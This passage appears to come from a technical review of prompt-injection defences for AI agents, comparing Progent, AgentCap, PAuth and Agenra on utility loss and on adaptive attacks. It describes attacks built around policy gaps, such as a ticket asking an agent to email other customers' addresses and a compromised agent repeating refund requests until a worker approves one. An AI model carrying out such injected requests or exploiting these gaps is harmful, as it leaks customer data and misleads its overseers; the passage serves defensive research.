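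Suresh and Gao also found that Progent blocked more work than their own system, AgentCap. In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o and no attack, Progent completed 68.04 percent of tasks and AgentCap completed 78.35 percent. They attribute the difference to generated policies that allow only the argument values the model anticipated. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, report little loss of utility. In all of these comparisons, researchers tested their own system against a competitor's, and the models and settings differed, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

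AgentCap's trust scores can also block legitimate work. Each agent starts with a score of 0.8. Every refusal reduces the score by 30 percent, and every normal result closes 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1. The paper's sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. A single mistaken refusal therefore lowers a new agent's score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal results before it can make a payment. The shop would have to set a lower threshold for refunds or start agents with a higher score.

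Researchers usually answer that a refusal doesn't have to end the task. Progent and AgentCap return the reason for the refusal to the model so it can try something else. PAuth asks the user, and Sharma and colleagues expect agents to learn to submit clearer tasks, with vague references already resolved. This can work for a reference like "the necessary channels", where somebody only has to name the channels. It is harder when the next step depends on a document nobody has read yet.

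### Attacks designed around the checks

An attacker who knows the rules can look for something they don't cover. Suppose the attacker is the customer on order A-1042, and she writes in her ticket that the confirmation should include the names and addresses of everyone who bought the same laptop. If the agent can look up those buyers, a Progent rule that restricts only `to` allows the email because the recipient is correct. An AgentCap policy that binds only `recipient` also allows it, unless a forbidden combination covers the lookup.

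This resembles two of the three causes that Suresh and Gao found behind the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o. In some, the attacker controlled an argument that the policy didn't bind. In others, the injected value arrived through an unlabeled field. The remaining attacks aimed to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. Suresh and Gao describe the first two causes as policy gaps rather than enforcement failures, a distinction that is useful for fixing them.

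Binding the body as well is difficult if the model writes it, because a sentence can combine data from many sources. An Agenra rule that accepts only the output of `FillTemplate` would stop the leak if the template cannot include other customers' details. The agent could then no longer write a personal reply, which is a reasonable limitation for a refund confirmation.

Testing against adaptive attackers is limited. AgentCap's benchmark results use the attacks that came with AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Shi and colleagues tested Progent against an adaptive attack that exploits users' mistakes, and report that Progent still reduced the attack's success substantially. They say Progent's scope excludes attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. A planted request for a 450-dollar refund would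 also be out of scope if the worker had asked the agent to settle the ticket as it saw fit.

Shivakumar and colleagues ran small live trials in which attackers adjusted their instructions over three attempts. Against an agent running on the Hermes model, one of five three-attempt attacks succeeded without a guard and none succeeded with Agenra, but the agent also completed none of its 15 tasks under Agenra. With the Qwen model, no adaptive attack succeeded even without a guard. The trials were too small to show how well Agenra resists a determined attacker.

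PAuth's test avoids part of the problem because its adversarial calls assume the attacker already fully controls the agent. Better wording in a planted instruction can't make a wrong account number match the slice. The attacker can still exploit the approval prompt, since PAuth counts a call as blocked when it asks the user for approval. A compromised agent could keep sending small variations of a refund until the worker, who may be approving most prompts by then, accepts one. Blocking further refunds on the order after the first mismatch would limit this, as would the refund service's check on the worker's limit.
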